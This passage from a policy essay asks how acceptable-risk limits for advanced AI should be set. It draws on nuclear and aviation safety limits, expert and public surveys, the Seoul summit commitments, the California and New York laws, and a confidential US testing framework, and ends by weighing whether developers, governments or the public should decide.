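The two limits could be applied to AI, which would change what a developer has to show in an inability argument. If the risk from a system without safeguards is below the lower limit, the developer needs no further measures. If the risk is between the limits, the developer still has to add any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A capability threshold meant to support an inability argument on its own should therefore correspond to the lower limit, which in the UK nuclear case is 100 times stricter than the upper one.

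Experts on AI policy seem to favor this system. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They supported a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and the rule about disproportionate cost for risks between the two (0.90).

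A second lesson is to say which harms share a limit. US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI company that applied the combined limit to each threat model separately would allow far more risk than the regulator intended.

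The limit on individual risk works poorly for AI on its own. A reactor mainly endangers the people who live near it, whereas an AI-assisted epidemic could reach almost anyone. A limit of one in a million a year for each of eight billion people would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year. AI therefore also needs a limit on total harm.

Benefits are also harder to compare. Nuclear power can be compared with coal because both produce electricity, but no existing industry offers the same range of benefits as general-purpose AI. Company revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it may miss most of the value of a scientific discovery. The risks people accept in everyday life are a weak guide to how much AI risk is acceptable, since a driver chooses to drive and gets the benefit, while someone who never uses AI can still die in an attack that it made possible.

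The surveyed experts gave only mild support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and were neutral about basing them on everyday behaviour (−0.02). They agreed more strongly that limits from other industries may not apply to AI (0.82).

### What the public has been asked

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, ran a public consultation on AI thresholds from July to October 2024, alongside the expert survey. It was open to anyone online, and 45 participants responded. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked six open questions, none of them about how much risk people would accept. The questions covered topics such as how appropriate thresholds based on computing power are and what requirements should apply to systems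 that exceed a threshold.

The participants in the consultation were not typical members of the public, so their answers can't show what level of risk a population would tolerate. At least three had also taken part in the expert survey. Participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, and the one they cited most, eleven times, was the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues. The consultation is still useful for its technical objections. For example, one participant wrote of risk thresholds that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

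Ordinary opinion polls reach more representative samples but usually don't ask how much risk people would accept. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Australians whether the potential benefits of AI outweigh the risks to society or the risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026, 64% said the risks were greater, up from 52% in 2024. People who give that answer may want a ban, stricter tests or no change.

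Other surveys ask how likely a disaster is. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that about one in three respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people to estimate the probability of extinction "in the next decade or two" and then rate its impact. These are factual questions, on which the public has the least to add to expert judgment.

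The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which questioned 933 Australians in 2025, comes much closer to the value question. Noetel, a co-author of the survey, describes the results in an article for the University of Queensland (2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

| What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI should be | 94% expect it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
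| Delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| Accepting a 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half would refuse |

These answers imply different limits. If the half of the sample who didn't refuse the 1% risk would accept it, then at least 44% of the sample both want AI to be as safe as flying and would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit. Holding both views could be rational, because the third question included an enormous reward and the first may have included none. But a regulator who used the first answer would set a far stricter limit than one who used the third. The question about delay is also hard to convert into a limit, because someone who would wait ten years to reduce the risk to 0.5% may still find 0.5% unacceptable.

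"As safe as aviation" is also ambiguous, because risk can be measured per flight or per year. Noetel gives a passenger's risk of death as one in 30 million per flight, and the total as about 150 deaths a year. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, but yearly deaths can be compared with forecasts. In the survey of biosecurity experts described earlier, respondents forecast that AI matching top virologists would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points. That is at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, eight times the aviation figure, so a regulator applying this standard would have to treat such a capability as too dangerous without safeguards.

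Noetel's headline comparison deserves more caution. He says expert forecasts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that of flying, as if five large airliners crashed every day. This implies about 600,000 deaths a year, but that figure is an average over a small chance of an enormous disaster, and it is based on forecasts of events that have never happened. People may reasonably judge a steady loss of life differently from a small chance of losing everyone, even when the averages are equal. The article also argues for stronger regulation and doesn't give the exact wording of the questions.

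### How much the wording matters

How a question is worded can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a critique of a later survey by the institute, says that wording changed respondents' estimates by a factor of 750,000 in the institute's 2023 survey on existential risk. That is as large as the difference between 5% and one in 15 million.

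The example concerns what people believe will happen rather than what they would tolerate, but questions about tolerable risk probably have a similar problem because they usually have to mention a probability. A person who rejects "a 0.01% chance of disaster" might accept "a 99.99% chance that nothing happens".

Researchers could reduce the problem by asking the same people to state the risk they would accept as a percentage, as one chance in so many, as expected deaths, and by comparison with a familiar risk. Answers that stayed roughly the same would be much better evidence of what people value than a single percentage. If the answers varied by a factor of a thousand, the regulator would know not to rely on any of them.

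In a deliberative panel, randomly chosen members of the public question experts who disagree with each other, discuss the issue, and then make a recommendation. The panel could work through the conflict between wanting aviation-level safety and accepting a 1% risk for a large benefit, which a ten-minute survey leaves unresolved. It could also consider questions that polls seldom include, such as whether a death caused by an attacker should count the same as one caused by a malfunction.

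Panels are small, and whoever writes the briefing can steer the result by choosing the examples and experts. Running two panels with briefings by different organisers would show how much the result depends on the briefing.

### What governments have fixed so far

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless they were adequately mitigated. Each company chooses its own thresholds, but is expected to get input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and to explain how it decided. The public has a weaker position, because the companies promised only to explain how, if at all, they involve it in assessing risks and safety frameworks.

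At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed on an ambition to identify thresholds for frontier AI risks, according to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*. The agreement didn't set a common limit, though it could eventually lead to one.

Legislators in two US states have been more specific. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must address risks of this size, so they can no longer exclude an attack with 200 victims by counting only threats to civilisation as catastrophic.

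The definitions specify how bad an event has to be but, like OpenAI's framework, don't set a maximum acceptable probability for it. The company therefore still makes that part of the value judgment.

Even the half that legislators have answered contains a judgement about what a life is worth. The laws put 50 deaths or serious injuries beside $1 billion of damage, which makes each casualty equivalent to roughly $20 million. OpenAI's framework puts thousands of casualties beside hundreds of billions of dollars, or roughly $100 million per casualty. These figures may not be meant as exchange rates, but a developer deciding whether a cyberattack counts as catastrophic will in effect use them that way.

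The US government has a framework for testing frontier models but has not told the public what the framework requires. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finalised the framework by the start of August and kept it confidential. Participation is voluntary, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

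The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework. Some secrecy would be reasonable, because companies could train their models on published test questions and a detailed threat model could help an attacker. But a government could publish its risk limit without revealing either. For example, it could state the highest yearly probability it would accept of an attack killing 1,000 people. As long as the limit is secret too, nobody outside the review can tell whether the reviewers apply a strict standard, a lenient one or none.

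### Developers, governments or the public?

The surveyed experts were clearer about who should not set thresholds than about who should.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
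| Companies alone | −1.43 |

These results are suggestive at best. Of the 379 people invited, 44% took part, and almost half of those who gave their location were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the survey did not cover whether thresholds are a suitable tool.

The case for letting developers decide is mainly practical. They know the most about what their systems can do, and they can change a limit in days, while a law may take years.

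However, a developer gets the revenue from a release, while people outside the company bear much of the risk. The experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Outside auditors can check the company's tests and estimates, but this doesn't make the limit fair if the company chose it in its own interest.

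Experts from the private sector were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the other experts supported doing so (0.70). They were also less keen on notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Self-interest could explain these differences, but so could experience of how unreliable risk estimates are.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. Governments already decide how much risk is acceptable from reactors and aircraft, can be voted out, and can enforce a limit on every company at once. They also have intelligence about attackers that companies lack. Companies could still keep their own limits alongside a government one. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that companies may tighten but not weaken, which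 would reduce the pressure on companies to match their least careful competitor.

Governments can also have their own reasons to accept more risk than their citizens would. CBS News reports that the White House has pressed ahead with advanced AI because of a prevailing belief that the US must outpace China, and that Trump called off an earlier signing of the order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. In Noetel's survey, 74% of Australians were more worried that their government would regulate AI too little than too much. Regulators would also need considerable expertise to check a company's risk estimates, although they would need much less to set the limit.

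Risks that cross borders are a harder problem for governments. A legislature in California can set a limit for companies whose models could help an attacker anywhere, but people in other countries who share the risk have no vote on it. The experts fairly strongly supported input from intergovernmental organisations (1.19), which could represent some of those people, but these organisations tend to move slowly and can seldom enforce their decisions.

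The public has a claim to be heard because it bears the risk, whatever its technical knowledge. Yet the experts gave public input the least support of the six sources they rated (0.66), well behind academic and research institutions (1.43) and behind companies (1.12). Some worried that ordinary people don't know enough to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask them how likely a model is to help a novice make a virus. But knowing more virology doesn't make someone's answer count for more on whether a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a deadly epidemic is worth faster medical research, so the worry is a much weaker reason not to ask the public about that.

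This suggests that experts should estimate what a capability would lead to, a public process should inform the limit on acceptable risk, and a government should adopt that limit and be accountable for it. Developers would then derive capability thresholds from the limit and let outsiders check how they did it.

Experts also make value judgements when they decide what to do about uncertainty, so the division between their role and the public's is not complete. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, for example, some respondents put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak above 0.1% and others put it below. A public panel that recommended 0.1% as the limit would therefore have to say how sure it wants to be that the risk is below it, or leave that choice to whoever does the analysis.
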